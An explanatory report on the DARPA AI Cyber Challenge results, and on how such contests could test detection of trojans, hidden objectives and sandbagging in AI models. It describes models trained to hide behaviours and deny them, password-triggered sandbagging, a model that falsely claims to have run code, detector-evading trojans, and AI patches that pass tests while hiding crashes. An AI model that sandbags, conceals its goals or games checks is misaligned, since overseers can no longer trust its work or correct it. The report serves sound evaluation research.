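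Nine of the planted flaws went undetected. Two of the hardest were in curl, a program for transferring data. To trigger them, an input had to pass through several steps of encryption or scrambling, and the language models' small mistakes accumulated over those steps. Others made PDFBox, a library for PDF files, hang or run out of memory. One shallow hang kept stopping the fuzzer before it could reach the deeper flaws, and different hangs looked so similar that the systems treated them as one.

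Every team's system also found at least one flaw that the organisers had not planted. These finds are strong evidence of ability, because the organisers did not know about the flaws and the language models had presumably not been trained on them. DARPA reported 18 such flaws in August 2025. Zhang and colleagues count 25 across ten projects, and say that teams patched 12 of the flaws. Their count is probably better, because they worked later and from the full database.

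Most of the unplanned flaws in the Java projects made a program run out of memory or exhaust its stack, the space it uses to keep track of nested tasks. A maintainer would still want to know about such a flaw, because an attacker could use it to crash a service, though probably not to take it over.

DARPA's cost estimate is harder to interpret. It reported an average of about $152 per competition task, which Carney's slides define as the cost of one success (a proof, a patch, a judgement of a report or a link). The same slides put total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Based on the submission counts in Zhang and colleagues, the seven teams made roughly 430 accurate submissions, so each cost more than $800, or about $190 counting only language models.

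DARPA may have used a broader count of successes, perhaps including duplicate proofs. Either way, $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000 during the final, or about $3,300 per accepted patch, excluding two years of development. DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bounties usually pay for a flaw that matters to the software's owner, whereas a contest "success" could be a correct yes-or-no answer.

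### What did the scoreboard measure?

The final scores below are from Carney's slides. The accuracy penalty is the sum of the four category scores minus the final score.

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Reports | Links | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
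| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, was far ahead on patches and links. Its system was also the only one of the top three to keep scoring in all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth.

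The likely cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, nearly a terabyte in total. Zhang and colleagues think this filled the disks of systems that did not manage their storage carefully, but they cannot be certain because each team chose which of its logs to send to the organisers.

Other teams had more ordinary failures. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and could not recover. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs, after Team Atlanta, but lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on POI, a Java library for office documents, without raising an alert.

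It is reasonable to reward reliability, because a tool meant to protect software without supervision is of little use if it runs out of disk space within days. Team Atlanta wrote that the contest demanded "extreme engineering reliability" as well as new ideas. But the scores are poor evidence of which ideas worked. Although a high score suggests that a team's methods were at least adequate, a low score might be due to either weak methods or a broken scheduler.

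The teams tried very different approaches. Team Atlanta combined many independent tools, including eight patching agents. Trail of Bits broke the work into small steps and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori gave its language models much more freedom to decide what to do. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, one of the smallest teams in the final, used AI to write over 90 per cent of its code. To compare these designs, researchers would need to run them again under the same conditions, which Zhang and colleagues considered too expensive for their study.

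The accuracy rule gave Trail of Bits second place over Theori. Theori led 227.0 points to 220.0 before the penalty, but it then lost 16.3 points and Trail of Bits lost 0.6. About 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were accurate, compared with 19 of 24 for Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits won $1.5 million more in prize money than Theori.

The result also depended on the points for links. In nearly every case, a system had produced its patch from its own proof, so the link between them was already established. Teams got 91 of 99 links right, and seven of the eight errors happened because the patch had failed. Link points therefore mostly rewarded teams again for their proofs and patches. Removing the link points from the final scores puts Theori ahead of Trail of Bits by about 161 to 154, though this comparison is rough because links also counted towards accuracy.

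The challenge was meant to test separately how well systems judged outside reports, but the final included only 13, too few to measure this well. Eight were correct, so a system that always answered "correct" would have got eight right. 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish did only slightly better, with ten and nine. Some teams, including Team Atlanta, endorsed a report only when they could match it to a proof, so they could never earn a point for rejecting a false one. Team Atlanta also endorsed two false reports.

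### How difficult were the challenges?

To test how much of the final was within reach of standard techniques, Zhang and colleagues also ran an ordinary fuzzer on the harnesses that contained planted flaws. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs often need carefully structured inputs, such as a valid spreadsheet, that random changes rarely produce.

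For repairs, Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose AI agents a working proof of each flaw. A simple agent from Team Atlanta's own system fixed 31 flaws, and the coding assistant Claude Code fixed 33. Experts checked these patches by hand because some that passed every automatic test were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system using only such techniques, but using them reliably, would have finished in the top three.

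That conclusion is plausible but hard to prove. In the experiment, the fuzzer did not have to search harnesses with no flaws in them, the patching agents did not have to find the flaws, and no system had to manage dozens of challenges at once. For example, one of Team Atlanta's agents could repair a particular Wireshark flaw in the laboratory, but in the contest the system allowed only 30 minutes for each flaw, and rebuilding Wireshark used up most of that time.

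The organisers' notes show that they included some easy flaws deliberately. They chose many of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd, a core component of Linux, to test patching and the removal of duplicates, so these flaws did not need to be hard to find. According to Zhang and colleagues, Team Atlanta built most of its lead from the third phase onwards, when many of its rivals missed flaws that standard techniques could have found or repaired.

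The language models did help find more flaws. Six of the seven teams each found between 7 and 16 of the 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer had missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in code changes, where a model could concentrate on a few hundred lines. Models also helped when an input had to satisfy a complicated format. Some systems could work out from the source code how to build a spreadsheet or compressed file that would reach the flaw.

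These results come from the models of mid-2025. Zhang and colleagues note that newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, are much better at finding and repairing flaws. The same contest would probably be much easier now, so the 2025 scores are more useful as evidence about how to run a contest than as a measure of what AI can do.

### Where the prize money went

The prizes came to $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*. Only $8.5 million of this depended on the final.

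| Stage | Who received it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Initial phase | Small businesses | $7 million |
| Semifinal, 2024 | Seven finalists, $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final, 2025 | Team Atlanta $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million, Theori $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

More than 70 per cent of the money was therefore available before anyone had a finished system. The semifinal prizes rewarded results and also funded each team's work for another year. Lacrosse, which scored 9.6 points in the final, had qualified for $2 million with its semifinal entry.

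On top of the government's prize money, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, and more than 100 organisations took part in some way. DARPA (2024) required teams to publish their systems under an open-source licence as a condition of accepting the prize money and competing in the final, so the prizes also paid for software that anyone could use.

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists that used their systems on important real software, with a limit of $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000 by the time this phase ended in March 2026.

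## Which of its features could carry over to contests on AI systems?

Most features of the AI Cyber Challenge could carry over to one kind of AI safety contest, in which organisers secretly train an unwanted behaviour into some models and entrants have to work out which ones. The organisers know the right answers, so a program can do most of the marking. It is less clear whether the winning method would also find unwanted behaviour that arose by accident.

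### Planted flaws with known answers

Researchers call a behaviour planted in this way a trojan or backdoor. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, and then it does what the attacker wants. Organisers usually plant a trojan by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted output.

The largest test of trojan detection was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, counts 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from road-sign classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. TrojAI was a research programme with a public leaderboard rather than a prize contest. IARPA chose the main teams and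 let outsiders submit detectors too, but outside participation was lower than IARPA had hoped.

In each round, NIST released some labelled models for practice and kept others secret on its own servers. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran without an internet connection. For each secret model, the detector returned a probability that the model contained a trojan. NIST's main measure in later rounds was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen model with a trojan a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

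The results date from 2024 or earlier and concern small models, but they are useful for designing a contest. In a language-model round that opened in April 2024, a detector called BAIT achieved a perfect score of 1. A model with a trojan has almost memorized its planted response, so BAIT tries each word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response and checks whether the model continues with suspiciously high confidence.

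Three other teams scored 1 in that round, and the secret test set contained only 12 models. The evaluators then ran the four detectors on another 12 models, whose trojans worked less than 95 per cent of the time. This time the scores varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly as well as guessing. A prize contest based on the official round would have ended in a four-way tie between detectors of very different quality. Weaker trojans don't always lower scores this much, however. In a 2023 round on question-answering models, they lowered the median score by less than 0.05.

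BAIT's developers also tested it on models they had altered themselves, using some planted responses from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate 2023 competition. BAIT averaged 0.98 across their experiments, compared with 0.61 for older methods. Contest material can therefore help researchers long after the contest, though only as practice once the answers are public.

False alarms were a persistent problem in TrojAI because clean models also have weaknesses. A classifier that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A TrojAI detector that flagged a clean model because of a natural trojan was marked wrong, even if the weakness was real. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a system could earn points for a flaw that nobody had planted,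 because the flaw still crashed the program.

### An automatic check

A program can easily score a yes-or-no answer about whether a model contains a trojan. Scoring is harder if entrants must describe the behaviour, as in an auditing game, where investigators search a model for a hidden objective or habit.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose. They trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A second AI model judged whether any guess was right.

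With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. That tool used another AI model to write many fragments of text, which the target model then completed outside the usual chat format. The target was more likely to reveal what it had learned to hide in this setting. Success also depended heavily on the behaviour. The basic agent identified a preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but excessive deference to users in only 17.

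This check would need changes before it could decide a prize. An entrant allowed ten guesses without penalty could make vague ones that fit many possible behaviours. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the check couldn't test whether the agent would raise a false alarm about a clean model. Teams would probably also dispute an AI judge's borderline decisions. Human judges are an alternative for some tasks. In a 2024 competition on interpreting image classifiers, 100 people looked at each team's reconstruction of a trigger and picked what it showed from eight options. For one TrojAI team's entry, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish but only 5 per cent recognised elephant skin, which is lower than random guessing would give.

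Organisers can also check repairs automatically. TrojAI's later rounds asked teams to remove a trojan without damaging the model, and scored them by a measure called fidelity:

*fidelity = share of attack success removed × share of normal accuracy kept*

If a repair cut the attack's success rate from 100 to 10 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, its fidelity would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because the two factors are multiplied, as with the availability score in 2016, an entrant cannot win by making the model useless. In an image-classification round, deleting some of the model's weights scored 0.52, and a more selective method scored 0.97. The formula covers only the triggers that the organisers planted, so a repaired model could still have others.

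Software repair has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues tested two general-purpose AI agents and found that 20 of 53 patches from one and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong despite passing every automatic test. Some hid the crash without fixing its cause. The review took two person-weeks, so a contest could review its finalists this way but probably not every submission.

### A penalty for false alarms

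Without a penalty for false alarms, an entrant could find every trojan by flagging every model. The best illustration of this difficulty is a game about sandbagging, which means a model hiding its abilities during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given them odd habits as decoys, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

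A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training a model on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

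Five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. But the decoys were a good idea, because if every strange model in a contest had the problem teams were looking for, the contest would reward them just for noticing strangeness.

The size of the penalty can decide who wins. Suppose 50 of the 100 models in a contest have a trojan. Team A finds 45 of the trojans but also flags 20 clean models. Team B finds 35 and flags two clean models.

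| Scoring rule | Team A | Team B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per trojan found, no penalty | 45 | 35 | A |
| Minus half a point per false alarm | 35 | 34 | A |
| Minus one point per false alarm | 25 | 33 | B |
| Share of all 100 models classified correctly | 75% | 83% | B |
| AI Cyber Challenge accuracy multiplier | 44.6 | 35.0 | A |

The teams would tie at a penalty of about 0.56 points per false alarm. The AI Cyber Challenge's multiplier would barely lower Team A's score, even though almost a third of its alarms were false. That leniency suited software patches, but it would be a poor choice if each false alarm led a buyer to reject a sound model.

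The right penalty also depends on how common trojans are. In a batch of 1,000 models with ten trojans, Team A's method would find nine but flag about 396 clean models, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real. Team B's would find seven and flag about 40 clean models. A buyer with few staff to investigate alarms would probably prefer Team B, while a military buyer might accept hundreds of false alarms to find two more trojans. An agency should decide which kind of buyer it has in mind before it publishes the scoring rule.

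Partway through TrojAI, NIST changed the scoring rule from cross-entropy to ROC-AUC. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes severely. If a detector gave a clean model a 90 per cent chance of having a trojan, the loss was 2.3, and at 99 per cent it was 4.6. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to cap them, which could improve a score without improving detection. ROC-AUC solved that problem, but it measures only how well a detector ranks the models, so a team could score highly without setting a threshold for rejecting a model.

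### Is planted behaviour easier to find?

The main objection to these contests is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. If so, a high score could give developers false confidence.

There is good evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects how easily it can be detected. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Their best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of attempts on the models trained on documents. On the models trained on conversations, its advantage over ordinary chat was modest, and it largely disappeared when those models were also trained more strictly not to confess. TrojAI's evaluators found that a trojan was much easier to detect if they had added it to a publicly available model, because a detector could look for suspicious differences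 from the original. When a behaviour arises by accident, there is usually no clean copy of the model to compare against.

However, Taylor and colleagues point out that deliberate training might make a behaviour harder to find. Their red team knew that investigators would examine the models, and trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model. If a model learned to sandbag by accident, its plan might appear in its written reasoning, whereas these models could sandbag without reasoning about it. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the password-based behaviour may be unusually easy to remove by training.

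*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a method can work on both kinds of behaviour. The researchers train a model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, random share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should need fewer changes to learn to show it openly than one that does not. In their own test models, this distinguished models with each of the five planted behaviours from clean controls, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do.

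They then tried the method on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. One version of Alibaba's Qwen model sometimes pretends to have run computer code. When training could change only 5 per cent of the trainable parameters, the model reached 64 per cent of the score that unrestricted training produced for this behaviour, but zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished a Google model that expresses distress in long conversations from two models that do not.

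This only partly answers the objection. Kane and colleagues already knew from earlier research which behaviours to look for, and they did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit. An investigator can use the method without knowing the trigger, but still has to guess the behaviour.

The evidence does not support a general rule that planted behaviour is easier or harder to find than accidental behaviour. A contest is most convincing when deliberate planting is the actual threat, for instance when a government department buys a model from a supplier it does not fully trust. To test for accidental behaviour, organisers could include some models with natural faults that researchers have confirmed but not yet published, though the organisers could never be sure that the "clean" models in the same test had no faults.

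### Credits, rehearsals and open-source release

Finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had ample donated model credits. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their allowance, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Credits would be less useful in a detection contest because many methods require more than chat access. An entrant may need to read a model's parameters, record its internal activity or train it further. Some methods need less access. BAIT worked on three of OpenAI's closed models, and the best tools in AuditBench did not examine the model's internals. But a company may hesitate to help strangers search its product for hidden faults. TrojAI and AuditBench avoided this problem by altering models whose parameters were already public, so they tested detectors on weaker models than the leading companies use.

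Rehearsals are easy to carry over. TrojAI had a small server where teams could check that their software ran, and the sandbagging game began with a trial on five simpler models, partly to make sure no information leaked between the teams. The danger is that entrants tune their methods to the test. NIST kept a third set of models in reserve to check for this. In the 2021 image-classification round it examined, it found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the secret test set through repeated submissions. Some teams had tuned their detectors too closely to the practice models, though, and detectors that did well in one round often did poorly on models from another. A final should therefore include kinds of trojan that did not appear in the rehearsals.

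Open-source release, a condition of DARPA's prize money, needs the most care. A repaired flaw stays repaired even if attackers study the tool that fixed it, but they can test a trojan against a published detector and keep adjusting the trojan until the detector misses it. TrojAI researchers demonstrated this risk with GRASP, a technique for planting trojans that evade a common family of detectors. An agency could require winners to give their detectors to government evaluators immediately and to the public later, but outsiders couldn't find the detectors' mistakes until then.

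Publishing a system does not guarantee that people will use it, either. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge built their systems for large cloud budgets that few volunteer programmers have. According to DARPA, Trail of Bits also released a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

### The two-year calendar

AI changes a lot in two years. TrojAI began with image classifiers in June 2020 and did not open a round on large language models until April 2024, more than a year after Meta's LLaMA models had made such a round practical. The programme ended without testing reasoning models or AI agents.

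The tests also shrank as the contest moved to newer kinds of model. The image-classification round of February 2021 had 288 secret test models, while the language-model round of April 2024 had 12, because large models cost much more to train and alter. An agency that wants to test current models may therefore struggle to afford enough of them to tell the leading teams apart.

One solution is to announce the goal and scoring rule at the start but choose the test models in the last few months. DARPA did something similar when it revised the AI Cyber Challenge between rounds. Entrants would have to build methods that work on unfamiliar models, which is what users need. They would also take on more risk, since TrojAI's teams had to do significant work to adapt their detectors to each new type of AI.

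### What can a public contest add to Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. Participants included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, over three times the total prize money in the AI Cyber Challenge, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

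Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. The finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge had found 79, though in a much smaller test and with older models. Still, a government that only wants to find many flaws quickly should give defenders access to the strongest available model rather than wait two years for a contest.

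Unlike Glasswing's total, a contest can provide a miss rate. Nobody knows how many flaws the partners' software contained, so 10,000 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. In the AI Cyber Challenge, observers could see how many planted flaws every system had missed and could compare teams on the same code. The same applies to hidden behaviour in AI models. A developer may have better tools than any entrant, but outsiders cannot judge those tools without a test whose answers the developer does not know.

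A contest can also direct effort to work that a stronger model has not solved. Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. SOFX's *Anthropic’s Glasswing Uncovers 10,000 Critical Software Flaws, Only 97 Fixed Upstream* (2026) reported that 97 of 23,019 possible vulnerabilities had been patched. The count came less than two months after the launch, so many repairs were probably still on the way. Even so, DARPA's decision to award three times as many points for a patch as for a proof now looks wise. A new contest could go further and pay only for repairs that a project's maintainers accept.

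Unequal access to models is a more awkward problem. Anthropic said in its announcement, which the software developer Willison quoted, that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. If a contest had been running that spring, a team that belonged to Glasswing could have used a much stronger model than a university team outside it, and the ranking would have depended partly on who had access.

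The gap did not last long. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, subject to conditions (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). 9to5Mac (2026) reported the same day that all customers would get models of the same class within weeks. Anthropic released one, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Such safeguards could interfere with a contest entry, because an honest search for vulnerabilities can closely resemble an attack.

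Organisers could address unequal access by limiting everyone to the same generally available models, which is fair but may leave the contest behind the state of the art. They could instead ask a developer to give all the finalists access to a restricted model on the same terms. Seven teams would be a small addition to a programme with some 200 members. If the developer did not want to give the teams direct access, the organisers could run the entries on a sealed server connected to the model, much as NIST ran TrojAI's detectors. Either way, the organisers would need a written commitment that the model would remain available until the final. An open-source tool built around the model would also be of little use to anyone who could not access the model after the contest.

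## Why is finding a flaw easier to score than showing there are none?

One working example proves that a system has a flaw, but showing that it has none means ruling out flaws for every input it could receive. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers could confirm a flaw by running one proof of vulnerability, which is an input that triggers the flaw.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ..." He knew of exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, trying them all can prove it correct. This is rarely practical. A function that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would take nearly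 600 years to try them all. An AI assistant that reads email has far more possible inputs, because it accepts any text. Formal verification can cover every input at once, but only if somebody can write an exact specification.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Testing can still put a limit on how often a system fails, provided that the organisers draw their tests at random from the inputs the system will meet in use. Suppose that each test has the same unknown probability *p* of failure and that the tests are independent. The probability that *n* tests all pass is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5 per cent:

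*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a system passes all *n* tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is the rate above which it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all.

After a million clean tests, the bound is three failures per million uses. If people then use the system a billion times, it could fail about 3,000 times or never, and the tests cannot show which.

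Modest goals require a manageable number of tests. To show that an email assistant obeys fewer than one in a thousand hidden instructions, an agency would need about 3,000 random tests without a failure, or about 4,700 if it allowed one failure. A goal of one in a million would take three million tests without a failure.

Picking a winner is harder when the systems are good. Suppose one assistant fails on average once in 10,000 attempts and another once in 100,000. If each takes 3,000 tests, there is a 72 per cent chance that neither fails and the contest ends in a tie, even though one assistant's failure rate is ten times the other's.

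The bound also holds only if the organisers notice every failure. If their check catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6 ÷ *n*. A crash is easy to notice, but a program that marks medical advice could easily miss a dangerous answer.

### The software-reliability results of 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because they need failure rates far below one in a million. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still expect to wait 114 years, and a single failure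 would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

The requirement is strict because airlines fly so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They reached the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after watching a system run for *t₀* hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours is:

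*probability of no failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting another million. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing for it to have an even chance of lasting another billion. The observer could start with more confidence than these odds reflect, but would need good reasons for it from outside the test.

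Both papers examined possible shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove flaws, and then extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. Even if the curve held perfectly, finding the last flaw that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing first finds the flaws that cause frequent failures, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new flaw, so strictly speaking the count of hours without failure should restart after every change, which is a problem for AI products because developers update them often.

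A second shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then take a vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two will very rarely fail at the same time. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every team.

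A developer's track record also helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all *n* of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After eight successes in eight uses, there is still an estimated 10 per cent chance that the next system will not be reliable enough.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can simulate far more operating hours. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that this had shifted the limits of testing. But it is then uncertain whether the testing equipment and the program that checks each answer are reliable. They also complained that other writers had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit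 depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. A contest could therefore support a claim of one failure in a thousand, and perhaps one in a million if the tests are cheap, but not one in a billion for a system that people use constantly.

### An opponent does not choose inputs at random

These calculations assume that the tests resemble ordinary use. An attacker looks for inputs that make the system fail, so the failure rate under attack can be much higher.

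A model might have a trojan that responds to one particular sequence of five words. Testers who picked five words at random from a list of 10,000 would hit the trigger about once in 100 billion billion attempts. The model would almost certainly pass a million such tests, and the bound of three failures per million would be correct for random inputs. But anyone who knew the trigger could make the model misbehave every time. Similarly, an attacker who finds one hidden instruction that works on an email assistant can send it to a million people.

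Extra testing gives defenders less protection than its volume suggests. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines an attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year testing a program, and a defender with the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours. After a year the attacker has found one flaw and the defender 100,000, but the defender has only a 10 per cent chance of having found the attacker's flaw. The defender's total seems to be ten times too high, because at the attacker's rate of one flaw per 1,000 hours, the defender would find 10,000. Anderson's figures imply about a million flaws in the program, so the chance would be 1 per cent, which strengthens the argument.

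The attacker needs only one flaw, while the defender has to find whichever one the attacker uses. The defender's extra hours would help much more if the program had only a handful of flaws, but nobody knows in advance whether a program has few flaws or many.

Organisers should test with hostile inputs instead of ordinary ones. The 3 ÷ *n* bound then applies to attacks of the kind in the test set, but not to an adaptive attack that somebody designs after studying the defence.

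### Patches that passed every check and were still wrong

A software patch is also correct only if no input can trigger the old flaw and the program otherwise works as it should. An automatic check can test only part of this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the checks missed in their patching experiment.

Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, the simple agent from Team Atlanta's system, tried to patch the 63 planted flaws. For each flaw, the agents received a working proof, the error report from the crash and a list of the function calls that led to it. They had three runs per flaw and could produce up to three patches in each run. After automatic checks on the build, the proof and the functional tests, two security experts reviewed the patches by hand.

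| | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the automatic checks | 57 | 53 |
| Of these, wrong according to the experts | 26 (46%) | 20 (38%) |
| Correct patches | 31 | 33 |

MultiRetrieval would have won 57 to 53 on automatic checks alone, but Claude Code led 33 to 31 after the review. Both margins are small, so the result is weak evidence of which agent is better, but a contest that relied on the automatic score would have paid the wrong entrant.

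Some of the worst errors involved infinite loops in the PDF library PDFBox, where a specially made file could make the program repeat the same code forever. The proper repair was to fix whatever prevented the loop from ending, but the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The patch passed because the test file no longer made the program hang, but the original mistake was still there. A fixed limit could also stop the program before it had finished reading a large, legitimate file.

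Another error involved Commons Compress, a library for opening archives such as zip files. The planted flaw let an attacker build an archive that used symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files, to place files outside the folder the user had chosen. A correct patch would check where each link led without changing it. One patch instead turned relative links, which give a location relative to the link itself, into absolute links, which give a full address on that computer. This stopped the attack and passed the functional tests, but the links could break if a user later moved the folder.

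Other patches fixed only one route to a flaw or introduced a new flaw. In shadowsocks-libev, for instance, a patch added an extra instruction to leave a loop, which made part of the program's encoding code unreachable.

More thorough checks probably help. Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits tested their patches against several proofs before submitting them, and only 16 and 21 per cent of their counted patches in the contest, respectively, were inaccurate. Shellphish also ran a fuzzer on each patched program for five minutes and had no inaccurate patches, though Zhang and colleagues suspect this was partly because it was selective about what it submitted. These rates are only loosely comparable with those in the experiment, because the teams patched different sets of flaws and the contest also counted duplicate patches as inaccurate.

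### What a contest can score instead

If organisers cannot score the absence of flaws directly, they can score how hard flaws are to find. The simplest measure is the number of flaws found per unit of effort. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an ordinary fuzzer found 34 planted flaws in 8,906 processor-hours over three runs, or one per 262 processor-hours. If the same fuzzer needed ten times as long per flaw on a new version of the software, that version would probably be better.

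However, a search can also slow down because the tool has reached its limits. Someone using only this fuzzer might have decided that the Java programs were almost free of flaws, when it had missed 19 of the 23 planted in them. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing systems under the same search, and a contest should use several search methods.

Organisers can also estimate the cost of a successful attack. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 500 succeeds, a success costs $1,000 on average. An agency can compare this with what an attacker would gain. An assistant that costs $1,000 to fool might be good enough to sort newsletters but not to approve payments. An unclaimed bounty is weaker evidence of what an attack costs, since people may not have looked hard, or may have found a flaw and sold it to somebody else.

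The measured price of a successful attack may be too high, because there may be a cheaper method that nobody in the contest tried. The price also tends to fall. The first success may take months of expert work, but once the method is public, other people can copy it for almost nothing. An organiser would have to repeat the measurement as attackers' tools improved.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

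Organisers can estimate the number of undiscovered flaws from the overlap between the flaws that different teams find. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

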